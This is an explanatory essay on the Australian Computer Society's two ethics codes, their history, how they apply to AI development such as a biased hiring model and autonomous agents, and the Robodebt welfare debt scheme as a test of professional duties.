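# The Australian Computer Society's codes of ethics and conduct and their application to AI work

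## What the two codes require and which is in force

The Australian Computer Society (ACS) is Australia's professional association for people who work in computing, which its documents call information and communications technology (ICT). It dates from 1966 and has more than 40,000 members, a figure given in Tarre (2026), *Australian Computer Society appoints Prins Ralston as CEO*, and in Reid (2026), *Ethical Issues for Computing Professionals*, a set of lectures for students at the University of Western Australia. Members must follow the ethical rules in two documents. The newer, the Code of Professional Ethics of 2023 (the Ethics Code), is built on honesty, trustworthiness and respect. The older, the Code of Professional Conduct (the Conduct Code), goes back to 2005 and has six values, with the public interest first. Neither mentions artificial intelligence, but both cover members who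 build or deploy AI and other automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or shapes decisions about people.

The ACS is not hard to join. Its National Regulations (ACS, 2023), the internal rules on membership, ethics and discipline, set out four grades. Associates must be over 16 and working in ICT or training for it. Members need knowledge at bachelor-degree level and relevant professional experience. Senior Members have done substantial further study or held positions of major responsibility, and Fellows have made a distinguished contribution to the field in Australia.

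Australia does not license programmers as it licenses doctors, so a person can write software or train models there for a whole career without joining the ACS. Bowern, Burmeister and colleagues (2006), in *ICT Integrity*, wrote that 80% of Australian ICT practitioners were not members. That figure is now twenty years old, and they gave no source for it.

### How the texts came about

The society had an earlier Code of Ethics, which it reviewed in 1975, heavily revised in 1985 out of concern about computer crime, and then changed only slightly for two decades. The text from those years, ACS's *Australian Computer Society Code of Ethics*, consists of a short policy statement, six "values and ideals" in the first person, and 37 standards of conduct that spell the values out. Under the first value, "Priorities", members must put the community's interests above personal or sectional ones. The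 society also had a Code of Professional Conduct and Professional Practice for day-to-day guidance. This code partly overlapped with the Code of Ethics but was easier to amend because it lay outside the National Regulations.

Michael Bowern and Oliver Burmeister, who sat on the society's Committee on Computer Ethics, wrote the 2006 paper with Don Gotterbarn, who chaired the ethics committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the American-based computing society, and John Weckert of Charles Sturt University. They thought a code needed review at least every ten years and that this one was long overdue. Many of their complaints were simply that the text was out of date, since it predated the internet and offshore outsourcing, but two were more fundamental.

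Bowern and colleagues saw vagueness as one problem with the ACS code. They noted that Australia's guild of systems administrators had written its own code because its members found the ACS one too general for their work. But they did not want a very precise code either, since in a fast-moving field it would be out of date almost as soon as a society approved it. They favoured general principles supported by details that refer to current best practice without naming particular techniques.

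Their other complaint was that the code had "no system of prioritisation" for conflicts between its clauses, which they thought were inevitable. Their model was the Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice, which the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society developed jointly and the ACS itself had adopted in 2004. Its eight principles are ranked, and concern for health, safety and welfare overrides them all.

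This second complaint is a little too strong, because "Priorities" did rank the community above sectional interests. But it ranked only interests, not duties. The duty to preserve confidentiality was under "Priorities", while the duty to protect the health and safety of people affected by one's work was three headings later, under "Social Implications". If keeping a client's secret would conceal a danger, a member had to weigh the two duties without any instruction about which took precedence.

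The committee hoped to put a new draft before the society's council in November 2006, but it took until 2010. Burmeister, who chaired the process, recalled in *A code of ethics in IT* (Merkel and Burmeister, 2015) that this was the first revision in 25 years. A student blog, *Australian Computer Society* (2011), reproduces the revised Code of Ethics, which opens with "The Primacy of the Public Interest".

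The history of the Conduct Code is less clear. The version table in the July 2012 text (ACS, 2012) lists a first version, which the society's Professional Standards Board approved in 2005, and a second in 2012, whose only stated purpose was "Corporate Identity Changes". Version 2.1 followed in 2014. The present wording probably came in with the 2010 revision, and nobody entered the change in the table. Otherwise, all of the 2012 wording, including the rule that the public interest prevails over the other values, would date from 2005, which is hard to believe. In 2006 the society's conduct code was outside the National Regulations, whereas the 2012 preamble places it inside them and describes it as the society's code of ethics. The 2012 text also opens with the same value as the 2010 revision.

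Work on replacing the 2010 Code of Ethics began in 2019. In January 2023 the society's president and chief executive, Tate and Vein, told members in *Notice of proposed alterations to ACS National Regulations* that the new text would replace the existing Code of Ethics in regulation 4. They called it the first substantive review of ethics in over a decade. Members had until 5 pm on 14 March to object in writing, and the Ethics Code gives that day as its adoption date. The code was launched publicly nine months later. Information Age (2024), the society's magazine, reported that it "went live in late December", and ACS (2024) sent members a notice about it in January.

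### The Conduct Code

The clauses below come from the 2012 text. Version 2.1, as Reid summarises it, has the same six values in the same order and differs by a few words. Each value has a short explanation followed by a list of things "you will" do, 38 in all.

1. The primacy of the public interest. Members place the public's interests above personal, business or sectional ones. They must identify the people their work could affect and "explicitly consider their interests". They must also raise with stakeholders any conflict between the work and the law, and declare their own conflicts of interest and conscientious objections early. Clauses on security, intellectual property and confidentiality complete the list.
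2. The enhancement of quality of life. Members protect the health and safety of those their work affects, and give due regard to how those people see things. They also try to increase those people's sense of competence and control.
3. Honesty. Members may not knowingly mislead a client about whether a product is suitable. They give realistic estimates, and they qualify any opinion that they know rests on limited knowledge.
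4. Competence. Members accept only work they believe they can do, and seek expert help where they need it. They find out which standards and legislation apply. They tell stakeholders when a project is not in the stakeholders' own interest, and they accept responsibility for the result.
5. Professional development. Members keep their knowledge current and encourage colleagues, staff and students to do the same.
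6. Professionalism. Members treat people with respect, take appropriate action against fellow members who breach the code, and never press anyone into a breach.

A precedence rule follows the six values. Where values conflict, the primacy of the public interest "takes precedence over the other values". The explanation of the first value adds that members should look after their immediate stakeholders only as far as this is compatible with their duties to the public. It also includes public health, safety and the environment in the public interest.

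Whatever the exact date of the wording, the precedence rule answers the 2006 complaint. Under it, a member must put public safety ahead of a client's wishes. The rule gives less guidance than Bowern and colleagues admired in the software engineering code, because it places the public interest above the other five values but doesn't rank those five. Suppose a manager wants a firm delivery date to show a customer, and the programmer can offer only a rough one. Honesty conflicts with service to a stakeholder, but no significant public interest is at stake, so the programmer has to decide without help from the rule.

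The clauses improve less on vagueness, though they are more concrete than the values. Some describe a task that a member either did or did not do, such as identifying the people their work could affect. Others require an attitude, such as to "have pride" in the profession. The ACS cautions that the list is not exhaustive and asks members to settle doubtful cases by the spirit of the code. According to the preamble, a breach could nonetheless support a claim of professional negligence.

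### The Ethics Code

ACS (2023) is shorter, with 26 clauses on two pages, and uses the softer "you are expected to" where the Conduct Code has "you will".

Three clauses cover honesty. Members must be open and truthful with employers, clients and the public. They must not misrepresent any action, situation or capability of their own or their employer's, including by omission. They also must not "remain silent" when they "detect unprofessional conduct".

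Trustworthiness has eight clauses. Members are expected to answer for their failures as well as their successes, manage conflicts of interest, and resist undue influence that would stop them complying with the code. They are also expected to respect the privacy and confidentiality of information they acquire, turn down work they lack the skills to do, and point out when a shortage of resources may affect the outcome. The last clause calls for systems that are "robust, secure and user-friendly".

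Respect has two parts, respect for others and respect for the profession. Respect for others includes a general duty to minimise harm to any stakeholder and to develop ways to mitigate harm that is unavoidable. It also requires members to identify and reduce risks to others, and not to discriminate unfairly, either in dealing with people or "in the design and function of systems". Respect for the profession includes educating the public about the benefits and drawbacks of ICT, joining public debate on matters within one's competence, caring for environmental sustainability, and raising the standing of the profession and of the ACS.

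The newer Ethics Code goes further than the older Conduct Code in several places. The Conduct Code covers discrimination in members' behaviour and in workplace hiring, pay and promotion. The Ethics Code extends the duty to the product, so an employer who treats staff fairly but ships an unfair system does not meet it. The duty to speak up is also wider. The Conduct Code requires members to act against other members who breach it, while the Ethics Code's clause on silence is not limited to members and would cover the conduct of a manager who never joined the society.

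Other duties have become less exact. The Ethics Code has no direct equivalent of the instruction to tell clients when a project is against their interests, though a member could reach the same result through the clauses on honesty. It also has no clear successor to the instruction to learn the relevant legislation. Reid reports that generality was a goal of the revision, partly so that the code could apply to new technology such as AI. The revision thus accepts some of the vagueness discussed in the 2006 paper so that the code can remain in use for longer.

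### The public interest in the two texts

The codes differ most on the public interest. The Conduct Code makes it the first value, partly defines it and gives it priority in conflicts. The Ethics Code uses the phrase only twice. In the preamble, the ACS itself strives "to protect the public interest", which places no duty on individuals. The duty on members is in clause 2.3.2(c), under respect for the profession, after a sentence about environmental sustainability: "Ensure that the public interest is defended." The Ethics Code doesn't define the public interest and has no rule for conflicts. In the preamble, the ACS tells members to exercise judgement in every professional situation, guided by the code's values and principles.

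Suppose a member is testing software for a company that makes insulin pumps and finds a rare fault that can double a dose. The company plans to fix the fault in next year's release. Until then, it considers the finding a trade secret and tells her not to disclose it.

Under the Conduct Code, the company can cite the clause on respecting stakeholders' proprietary interests. That clause belongs to the fourth value, competence, and the precedence rule ranks it below public safety. The company might do better to cite confidentiality, which the drafters, rather awkwardly, listed under the public interest. But the explanation of that value permits her to safeguard a client's interests only where they do not conflict with her duty to the public. Under either argument, the patients' safety takes priority over the company's secrecy, though the code does not specify whom she should inform or when.

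The Ethics Code requires her to respect confidential and proprietary information, but also to minimise harm, mitigate risks to others and see that the public interest is defended. It does not rank these duties. Most members would surely still conclude that the hospitals must be told about the fault, and on balance the clauses support that conclusion. But she would have to argue for it, and her employer could use the same code to argue against it. Where the danger is less stark than a doubled dose, such as a system that wrongly refuses a payment to a small number of people, two honest members could read the code and reach different conclusions.

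Reid tells students that the two codes are consistent and express the same values in different ways. This is true in the narrow sense that a member can comply with both, since no clause of one forbids what the other requires. But it understates the difference, because a member who reads only the Ethics Code lacks the precedence rule that a member who follows both can rely on.

### The present status of the Conduct Code

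It therefore matters whether the Conduct Code still applies, but ACS's own web pages present it inconsistently. In April 2026, ACS's *Professional Ethics, Conduct and Complaints* labelled it "Code Under review". On the same page, ACS told members to act in accordance with the "Codes" but mentioned a possible disciplinary process only for breaches of the Ethics Code. In January 2026, *Professional competence, confidence and conduct*, on the society's membership site, stated that a breach of either code may lead to disciplinary proceedings. An index of rules on ACS's website in November 2025 listed the Ethics Code, marked "NEW", and listed the Conduct Code twice.

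In the most recent account, from August 2026, Reid taught that members should follow the Ethics Code and the Conduct Code together, and that the society was revising the older Conduct Code to align it more closely with the Ethics Code. Reid's slides still linked to version 2.1 of the Conduct Code, and Reid had checked the links in mid-July. This suggests that version 2.1 was still current and the revision unfinished more than three years after the society adopted the Ethics Code.

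This evidence favours treating both codes as in force. A code still applies while it is under review. The notice from Tate and Vein proposed replacing the old Code of Ethics but did not propose withdrawing the Conduct Code, which the society has continued to publish since. The page that mentions discipline only for the Ethics Code is better read as an omission than as a repeal, given what the membership site had told members three months earlier.

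The Ethics Code has a firmer formal basis than the Conduct Code because it is section 4 of the National Regulations. The latest edition of the Regulations in circulation dates from March 2023, and there is little reason to think it has lapsed. The society's November 2025 index included the Regulations, and in its notice for that year's annual meeting ACS (2025) described itself as an incorporated association under the law of the Australian Capital Territory, the legal form it had when it made the Regulations. The Conduct Code has no section in the March 2023 edition, although its 2012 preamble describes it as part of the Regulations. Its force therefore depends on the authority of the Professional Standards Board and on the society's continued statements that members must observe it.

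The imbalance could matter because of one sentence in the preamble to the Ethics Code, which states that members may have obligations under other codes of ethics, but that these "should not detract from" their obligations under this one. The drafters probably had in mind the codes of other professional bodies, such as those for engineers or accountants. Still, if a member accused of breaking a client's confidence relied on the precedence rule, the sentence might be used against that defence. The member could reply that the rule takes nothing away from the Ethics Code and only supplies an order of priority where that code has none, which seems the better reading.

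In aligning the codes, the society could keep the precedence rule in the revised Conduct Code, or it could recast that code around honesty, trustworthiness and respect and drop the rule. Without the rule, members would again have no stated order of priority when their duties conflict, which Bowern and colleagues criticised in 2006.

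## How the duties are applied to building and deploying AI

Neither code mentions AI, so anyone applying them to it has to interpret clauses about "work", "systems" and "products". The passages of the later version 2.1 of the Conduct Code that Reid showed students in August 2026 do not mention AI either.

The Ethics Code can be applied to AI without much reinterpretation. In its preamble, ACS addresses the people who "plan, build, deploy and maintain" the systems society relies on, and offers them guidance for the future "as circumstances and technologies change". ACS reasons that people with specialist knowledge have a responsibility towards everyone else because most people have limited understanding of these systems and little control over them. This reason applies more strongly to a model that ranks job applicants than to a payroll program, because applicants can rarely check their scores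 the way employees can check their payslips.

### The society's guidance on AI

In June 2021, almost two years before it adopted the Ethics Code, the society published *The Ethics and Risks of AI Decision-Making*, a report on AI and professional responsibility. In its summary of the report, the society warned that many businesses were letting AI systems make decisions without good governance, and gave IT professionals a role in ensuring accountability. Peter Leonard, who chaired the society's AI Ethics Committee, wrote the foreword. ACS's *Robodebt was an AI ethics disaster*, an article in Information Age, quotes his view that many organisations fail to fit automation properly into a chain of decisions that also involves people, and so rely on it too much or use it in the wrong setting.

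According to the report, data scientists and IT professionals are "straddling both sides of the divide" when they design, test and implement such systems. The report found that many non-technical executives, including risk specialists, were still developing the skills they needed, and that the technology was advancing faster than many senior managers' competence. It therefore called for IT professionals to have suitable tools and methods, understand their responsibilities, and be able to guide their organisations through the change.

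That describes a role more than a set of duties. It is much more useful to an engineer whose managers want guidance than to one whose managers have rejected it. The report also noted that Australia had no regulation to ensure that AI was fair, accountable and transparent, and argued that formal regulation might be necessary where the risk of harm was high or too uncertain.

More practical help came after the Ethics Code. In January 2024 ACS promised members online resources, including case studies, for that March. ACS now offers AI case studies for download, adapted from real cases in *Artificial Intelligence* (Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2019), a discussion paper that CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, produced for the federal government. The paper proposed eight principles, including fairness, explainability, accountability and a right to contest decisions, and tested them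 on incidents. In one, the Houston school district used a proprietary system to assess teachers and dismiss some of them. The teachers' union challenged the system in court because nobody outside could see how it worked. The district settled and stopped using it.

The ACS presents its case studies with the caution that an ethical dilemma does not always have a clear answer and that members must also consider the law. The studies accompany a members-only Ethics Education Program. Its three modules take about ten hours in total and cover AI ethics, cybersecurity, privacy and professional conduct. Members who finish the program earn a digital badge and credit towards continuing professional development. The ACS encourages all members to take it but does not describe it as compulsory, and says it does not replace formal ethics training.

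ACS's *Professional Ethics Committee* drafted the Ethics Code, while a separate AI Ethics Committee had a mission to establish guidelines and frameworks for developing and using AI in Australia, according to ACS's *Artificial Intelligence & Ethics Committee Members*. ACS's *AI in Society Committee* is probably the AI Ethics Committee's successor, because five of the earlier committee's seven listed members also appear in ACS's *AI in Society Committee Members*. It has a milder mission, which is to promote awareness and understanding of AI and to support the creation of frameworks. Its vice chair, the data ethicist Theresa Anderson, also sits on the Professional Ethics Committee. Guidance from an AI committee becomes a clause of either code only if the society adopts it as one.

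The 2019 cases predate the generative models and AI agents that many members now work with. Chung (2026), chair of the society's New South Wales branch, addressed these in a January article for members, *Why professionalism in tech matters more than ever in 2026*. Chung listed agent orchestration, evaluation, monitoring and critical thinking about AI outputs among the skills members should build. Chung also wanted ethics, bias awareness and privacy built into every workflow that uses AI, and reminded members to adhere to the society's code. The article is partly an advertisement for membership and does not apply any particular clause to an agent, but it shows that a senior office-holder regards work with agents as covered by the existing duties.

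### Reid's reading

Reid makes a more developed argument in lectures, holding that AI is "fundamentally" no different from other computing. In Reid's view, students should handle an AI problem as they would any other: identify the people to whom they owe a duty, estimate the harm to each, rank the duties, and look for alternatives and room to negotiate.

According to Reid, the same duties are harder to apply to AI. An AI system's effects are further in time and space from its author, it is very unclear who is responsible for them, and with deep learning, possibly nobody understands how the system reaches its decisions.

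The lectures are less helpful on how the codes settle such cases. Reid lists the relevant clauses of both codes for a conventional dilemma about a programmer tempted to copy a colleague's code, but the AI cases end in multiple-choice questions without citing any clauses. In one of these cases, an analyst has posts from 10,000 Twitter users who agreed to take part in a study, and a supposedly anonymous set of posts from five million users. The supplier failed to remove some user names, and the analyst finds that a machine-learning system can identify many of the five million.

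The Ethics Code's privacy clause covers any personal information that "comes into your possession", so it applies to the analyst even though the supplier made the mistake. One of the options Reid offers, publishing the results and keeping quiet about the breach, would be hard to reconcile with this clause. The clause does not settle whether the analyst may remove the names and carry on or must return the data.

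### A hiring model that marks women down

Amazon developed an AI system to assess job applicants but cancelled the project after finding that the system was biased against women, according to IBRS's *Case Studies in AI Ethics*. Reid lists the tool among the cases in the CSIRO paper.

Suppose an ACS member works for a firm that sells similar software, built on a model trained on its clients' past hiring decisions. She takes a thousand old applications and makes two copies of each, identical except for signs of the applicant's sex, such as a first name or membership of a women's football club. The model usually scores the woman's copy lower. A bank is due to start using the product in three weeks. Her manager wants to deliver on time and fix the fault in the next release, and points out that a human recruiter will make the final decision anyway.

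She has to tell her employer what she found, and the bank has to know before it relies on the scores. The Ethics Code requires openness with employers and clients and forbids misrepresenting a product's capability "by omission", so she could not tell the bank that the software ranks candidates fairly without mentioning the test. The Conduct Code requires the same in more specific clauses. Members may not knowingly mislead a client about a product's suitability, and they must advise stakeholders when they believe a product is not in their best interest. They must also raise potential conflicts between their work and the law, and Australian law prohibits sex discrimination in hiring.

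Neither code clearly requires her to tell the women that the model has marked them down. The Conduct Code obliges her to identify them and consider their interests. The Ethics Code requires her to be honest when dealing with the public, but she doesn't deal with the applicants. Dawson and colleagues' principles go further, requiring that people know when an algorithm affects them and have an efficient way to challenge its output.

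The Ethics Code probably requires her to refuse to release the model, at least for her own part in it, because the code rules out unfair discrimination "in the design and function of systems" and tells members not to let others' influence stop them complying. The manager's point about the recruiter is weak because if the model places women near the bottom of a list of 800, the recruiter may never open their applications. This is the over-reliance that Leonard warned about. A recruiter who read every application without seeing the scores would be a safeguard, but then the bank would have little reason to buy the product.

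The Conduct Code supports refusal less directly. Its discrimination clause concerns the workplace, where members must confront attempts to limit diversity and ensure that employment opportunities depend on "actual skills and performance". The clause was presumably written for members who hire or manage people, but its wording also covers a hiring model, which distributes employment opportunities. It would not cover a loan model with the same fault, so a member would have to rely on broader language about equal access to the benefits of technology. In either case the precedence rule supports her refusal, because the applicants' interest in a fair and lawful process is, on any ordinary understanding, a public interest, while the delivery date is a business interest.

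Repairing the model is harder than either text suggests. The Ethics Code requires members to identify and mitigate risks to others, to point out any shortage of resources that may affect the outcome, and to turn down work they lack the skills to do. Deleting the field for sex would not be enough, because the model can infer sex from names, clubs and career breaks. She would have to retrain the model, repeat the paired test and seek help if the gap remained.

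She would also have to decide what counts as fair. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply, and a sound skills test shows that 100 of the men and 40 of the women can do the job. A model that shortlists exactly those 140 people selects 50% of the men and 40% of the women. To select half of each group, it would have to add ten women who failed the test. Both results are fair in some sense, but no model can produce both from these applicants. The Conduct Code's reference to actual skills favours shortlisting only those who passed. The Ethics Code prohibits only unfair discrimination and does not define "unfair". Dawson and colleagues acknowledged that developers sometimes have no "right" choice because people dispute what is optimal.

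If the manager insists on delivery, she should take the matter higher in the firm, which both codes support. If the manager is also a member, the Conduct Code forbids pressing her into a breach, and ACS offers support for "appropriate action, including whistle-blowing" against members who behave unethically. But neither code says whom to approach in what order, such as manager, board, client and then regulator, or when she may disclose confidential test results outside the firm. On balance, the clauses justify telling the bank, which is a client and would bear part of the legal risk. They give much weaker support for going to a newspaper.

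### Where the clauses fit badly

The codes are fairly easy to apply to the hiring example because the engineer can measure the fault and knows who is responsible for it, whereas engineers often lack both pieces of information.

Both codes require members to accept only work they are competent to do. On a strict reading, this could mean that nobody is competent to release a model whose outputs nobody can explain, which would rule out most of modern machine learning, including systems that perform well and do little harm. A lenient reader might require only that the engineer know how to train and run the model, but that standard is too low.

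In one of Reid's cases, researchers find that judges in parole hearings are harsher late in the morning and late in the afternoon. Developers train a model on 1,000 cases, leaving out those from the harsh hours, and the pattern disappears, though the model cannot explain its recommendations. One answer offered to students is that the system should replace judges because it is clearly more accurate. A competent engineer would reject that answer because the test shows only that one bias has gone and does not measure accuracy. The model may also have copied all the judges' other prejudices from the remaining cases.

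Competence in such work is better understood as the ability to test a system for its intended use and to know the limits of the test. Dawson and colleagues took a similar position on explanation. They compared explaining a model by its inner workings to explaining a person's decision by brain chemistry, and thought an account of the person's priorities much more helpful. They still considered secretive "black boxes" unacceptable where the public interest is at stake. The Conduct Code's honesty clauses may be more useful here than its competence clauses, because they require members to qualify opinions that they know rest on limited knowledge. An engineer who cannot explain a model can still comply with them by stating plainly what she has not been able to check.

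Accountants now have a stricter rule. Their international code requires them to understand, explain and evaluate the technology they use, and does not let them rely on unexplained outputs, according to Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *Technology does not break the Code. But it does test it*. Computing could not simply copy this rule, because an accountant who signs an opinion can often refuse to use an opaque tool and do the analysis another way, but the engineer who builds the tool cannot. The rule would be more suitable for members who use AI to advise clients than for those who train models.

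Accountability raises a different problem, because the duties fall on individuals and AI products usually come from several organisations. The Ethics Code makes members accountable "for all you undertake", and the Conduct Code has them accept responsibility for their work. For example, an American company might train a language model, an Australian firm might adapt it to read job applications, a contractor might connect it to a bank's systems, and the bank might choose the cut-off score. Each could do its own part competently without anyone testing the combined system on real applicants.

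The clause on risk helps more than the clause on accountability because it covers risks to others "associated with your work", not only faults in the work itself. On that reading, the contractor could not rely solely on the supplier's promise that the adapted model was fair. The contractor would have to ask for test results or run a test, and tell the bank if neither was possible. This duty is reasonable but demanding for someone hired for a fortnight to write an interface, and the code does not specify how far along the supply chain a member must look.

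AI agents make this more difficult. They carry out multi-step tasks, changing files and sending messages without a person approving each step. Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns* cites a 2025 survey of more than 500 technology leaders in which 48% were already deploying or adopting such systems. It also describes an ACM policy brief which found that recent American and multinational guidance did not fully resolve who is accountable for what agents do. If an agent emails rejections to 300 applicants overnight, the better reading is that the member who deployed it undertook to deploy a system able to do so, and therefore had to limit its permissions and monitor it, though she might object that she never undertook to send the emails. The ACS could remove this doubt with one sentence. APESB, the ethics board for Australian accountants,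 proposes to do so in its *Draft AI Guidance and Illustrative Examples* (2026), under which members who use AI remain responsible for the outcome and cannot rely on an AI tool to form an opinion.

The duty to speak up has a different kind of gap. The Ethics Code forbids silence about "unprofessional conduct", but a system can be unsafe even when everyone involved has behaved well. A hiring model might pass careful tests and then perform worse because the people applying for jobs have changed. An engineer who notices this has found no misconduct, so the clause does not apply until she tells her manager and he chooses to do nothing. By then the model could have been rejecting good applicants for months.

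Other clauses, including those on mitigating risk and on misrepresentation by omission, partly fill the gap. The older code does somewhat better because its duties to raise legal conflicts and to warn stakeholders about unsuitable products apply to the work itself, whether or not anyone is at fault. A direct duty to report signs that a system may cause harm would be simpler than either code's approach.

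### Can general duties keep up?

Defenders of the codes can reply that general duties stay useful longer than specific rules. The duty to mitigate risks to others applies to facial recognition, hiring algorithms and AI agents, but a clause written in 2019 about the first two would not have helped with agents. When Tate and Vein proposed the Ethics Code to members, they wrote that it would modernise the existing code and ensure it could "rise to future needs". Dawson and colleagues likewise thought an AI framework should update existing laws and ethical standards to apply to new technology rather than rewrite them.

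The hiring example supports this, since the Conduct Code's clauses are more than a decade old and still cover most of what the engineer should disclose. Other professions have also kept their general principles. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the AI researchers' society, adapted its code from the ACM's general code for computing and applies it to anyone who uses AI "in an impactful way". Under APESB's draft, the accountants' fundamental principles apply equally when a member uses AI.

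But these examples also suggest that general duties are not enough on their own. The AI researchers thought it worth writing a version for their own field, and the accountants' board is adding guidance and worked examples to its principles. Bowern and colleagues recommended much the same combination for the ACS in 2006. The society has the principles, but its more detailed material on AI consists largely of cases from 2019 and a course for members.

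The Conduct Code's preamble refers to a separate Code of Professional Practice, a set of guidelines with advisory material on areas such as project management, software engineering and network management. More detailed guidance on AI could go there. It could specify what a member must test before releasing a model, what to obtain from a supplier, and whom to tell when a deployed system begins to fail. The society could revise this guidance without amending the Code of Ethics or the Conduct Code.

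## Robodebt as a test of the codes

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 and demanded money from welfare recipients on the basis of a faulty automated calculation. It led to an argument in the ACS's magazine about how much the people who built the system were to blame. The Conduct Code applied to ACS members throughout those years, but the Ethics Code came more than three years after the scheme ended.

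### How the scheme calculated debts

Australian welfare recipients report their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the agency that pays them, and their payment for that fortnight falls once their earnings pass a threshold. The tax office also holds income figures, but employers had to give it only a total for the year. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran Centrelink, had long compared the two sets of data by computer, and its staff had investigated the discrepancies by hand.

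Robodebt replaced most of that manual work. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the steps. DHS divided a person's income for the tax year by 26 to get a fortnightly average, then compared that average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, DHS invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported. If they could not, DHS demanded that they repay the benefits that the supposed extra income would have ruled out.

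Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefits, earning nothing, and reports all of this correctly. Her income for the year is $26,000, so averaging assigns $1,000 to every fortnight. Because she reported no earnings for the 13 fortnights on benefits, she appears to have hidden $13,000. The debt is smaller than that because it covers only the benefits she was supposedly overpaid. If, to take simple figures, the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200, an income of $1,000 would reduce it by $400. Over 13 fortnights, that makes a debt of $5,200, although she owes nothing.

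Averaging is accurate only for people with steady pay. *Robodebt*, a case study of the scheme by Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2024), reported that only 2–6% of people on the two payments most affected had stable earnings. The others could correct the figure with evidence such as payslips, but at launch DHS was asking about income from two to seven years earlier, and some employers had since closed. DHS had legal powers to get the information from employers itself, but one of the scheme's main savings came from leaving that work to recipients.

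### Scale and compensation

DHS raised debts against 433,000 people, about 2% of Australian adults. Before the scheme, its staff had sent just over 20,000 compliance notices a year. By late 2016 the system was sending that many a week. Two court challenges succeeded in 2019, and the government withdrew the scheme that November, shortly after its Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. According to Clarke and colleagues, the government repaid $746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

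Compensation took longer. A 2021 agreement provided $112 million, but it did not take account of what a later public inquiry uncovered. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further class action settlement of $548.5 million. About 125,000 people will share $475 million of it, an average of $3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

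Compensation payments to robodebt victims were due before the end of 2026 (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). Parliament passed the necessary exemptions in September (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The company that funded the class action was still in dispute over the payout, and Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reported its appeal in late August.

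### The argument within the ACS

In early 2017, while the Commonwealth Ombudsman was investigating complaints, Anthony Wong, then the society's president, discussed the matter in the ACS column *A case for professional standards*. Wong accepted that the government should recover overpayments but asked how a "Duty of Care" could ensure that automated systems were fit for purpose. Wong wanted some human oversight of government algorithms such as Centrelink's, and was concerned about standards in a field where a large international survey had found that 69% of programmers were at least partly self-taught.

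In the column, Wong came close to identifying the central fault by quoting an academic's objection that Centrelink was using income data for a purpose it did not suit. But Wong did not cite the Conduct Code or advise members who might be working on the system, which ran for almost three more years.

Craig McDonald, a Fellow of the ACS and emeritus professor of informatics at the University of Canberra, was much blunter in Information Age in 2020. McDonald wrote that "a small cluster of ICT people" had seriously distressed hundreds of thousands of Australians, some to the point of suicide. The cluster included analysts, architects, data engineers, software engineers and project managers. McDonald thought they "seem to have failed utterly" to meet the Conduct Code's values of the public interest and quality of life. On competence, McDonald asked what competent data scientist or software engineer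 could build a system that averaged income in this way.

The charge of incompetence is the most convincing, because the fault can be seen in the arithmetic. The Conduct Code also tells members to find out which legislation applies to their work. Social security law based a person's entitlement on what they had actually "earned, derived or received" in the fortnight, and an analyst who looked up that rule would have seen that an annual average did not show this. The Ethics Code would have been less useful here because it has no clear equivalent to the instruction to check legislation.

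The public interest is harder to apply than McDonald allowed. The government presented the scheme as a defence of public money, promising in its 2015 budget "zero tolerance for rorting" (cheating) and net savings of about $1.5 billion. A programmer could sincerely have believed that the scheme served the public interest, and the precedence rule does not settle a conflict when both sides claim the public interest. The clause on identifying the people affected and considering their interests is more helpful, because it would have led the programmer to ask what the system would do to a casual worker.

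McDonald also listed the excuses people give for not acting: they were only following instructions, they had no idea it could happen, they tried to tell someone, they had a minor role, or speaking up would have caused trouble. The precedence rule leaves little room for the excuse of following instructions, and fear of causing trouble is understandable but does not cancel a duty. Ignorance is a fair defence only for someone who made a reasonable effort to find out. But a member who tried to tell a manager may have done everything the Conduct Code clearly requires, since it sets out no next step.

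Peter Leonard blamed a lack of human oversight. In his foreword to the society's 2021 report on AI decision-making, which ACS quotes, he described a calculation that is correct when properly applied but can be wrong, unfair and illegal when an organisation applies it more broadly without considering possible errors or providing for human intervention. The history partly supports him, since DHS had used income averaging for some 30 years but only as a last resort.

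Human involvement alone would not have been enough. From July 2015, before the automated system was ready, DHS staff applied the same approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. Dividing by 26 gave the same wrong answer whether a clerk or a computer did it. Oversight helps only if the reviewer has the time and authority to find out what the person earned, and DHS did not have enough staff for that. It expected 867,000 interventions over three years but could carry out fewer than 30,000 manual investigations a year, about a tenth of what it needed, according to ACS's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*.

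### Ministers and senior officials

The official inquiries focused on people much more senior than the programmers. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which set welfare policy, had warned in 2014 that the proposed averaging was unlawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not disclose the averaging or the legal problem. In the preface to the commission's report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes criticised how far public servants went to "oblige ministers on a quest for savings", and described dishonesty and collusion to hide the fact that the scheme had no legal foundation.

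In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found serious corrupt conduct by two officials. Mark Withnell of DHS had intentionally misled DSS officers during preparation of the Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson of DSS had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors, partly because key admissions could not be used as evidence in criminal proceedings.

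The two inquiries differ over Scott Morrison, the minister for social services in early 2015 and later prime minister. The Goulburn Post reported that the Royal Commission rejected as "untrue" his evidence that officials had told him averaging was established practice. The anti-corruption commission cleared Morrison and three officials of corrupt conduct. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) argued that the anti-corruption commission had rejected the Royal Commission's key findings about him in its report.

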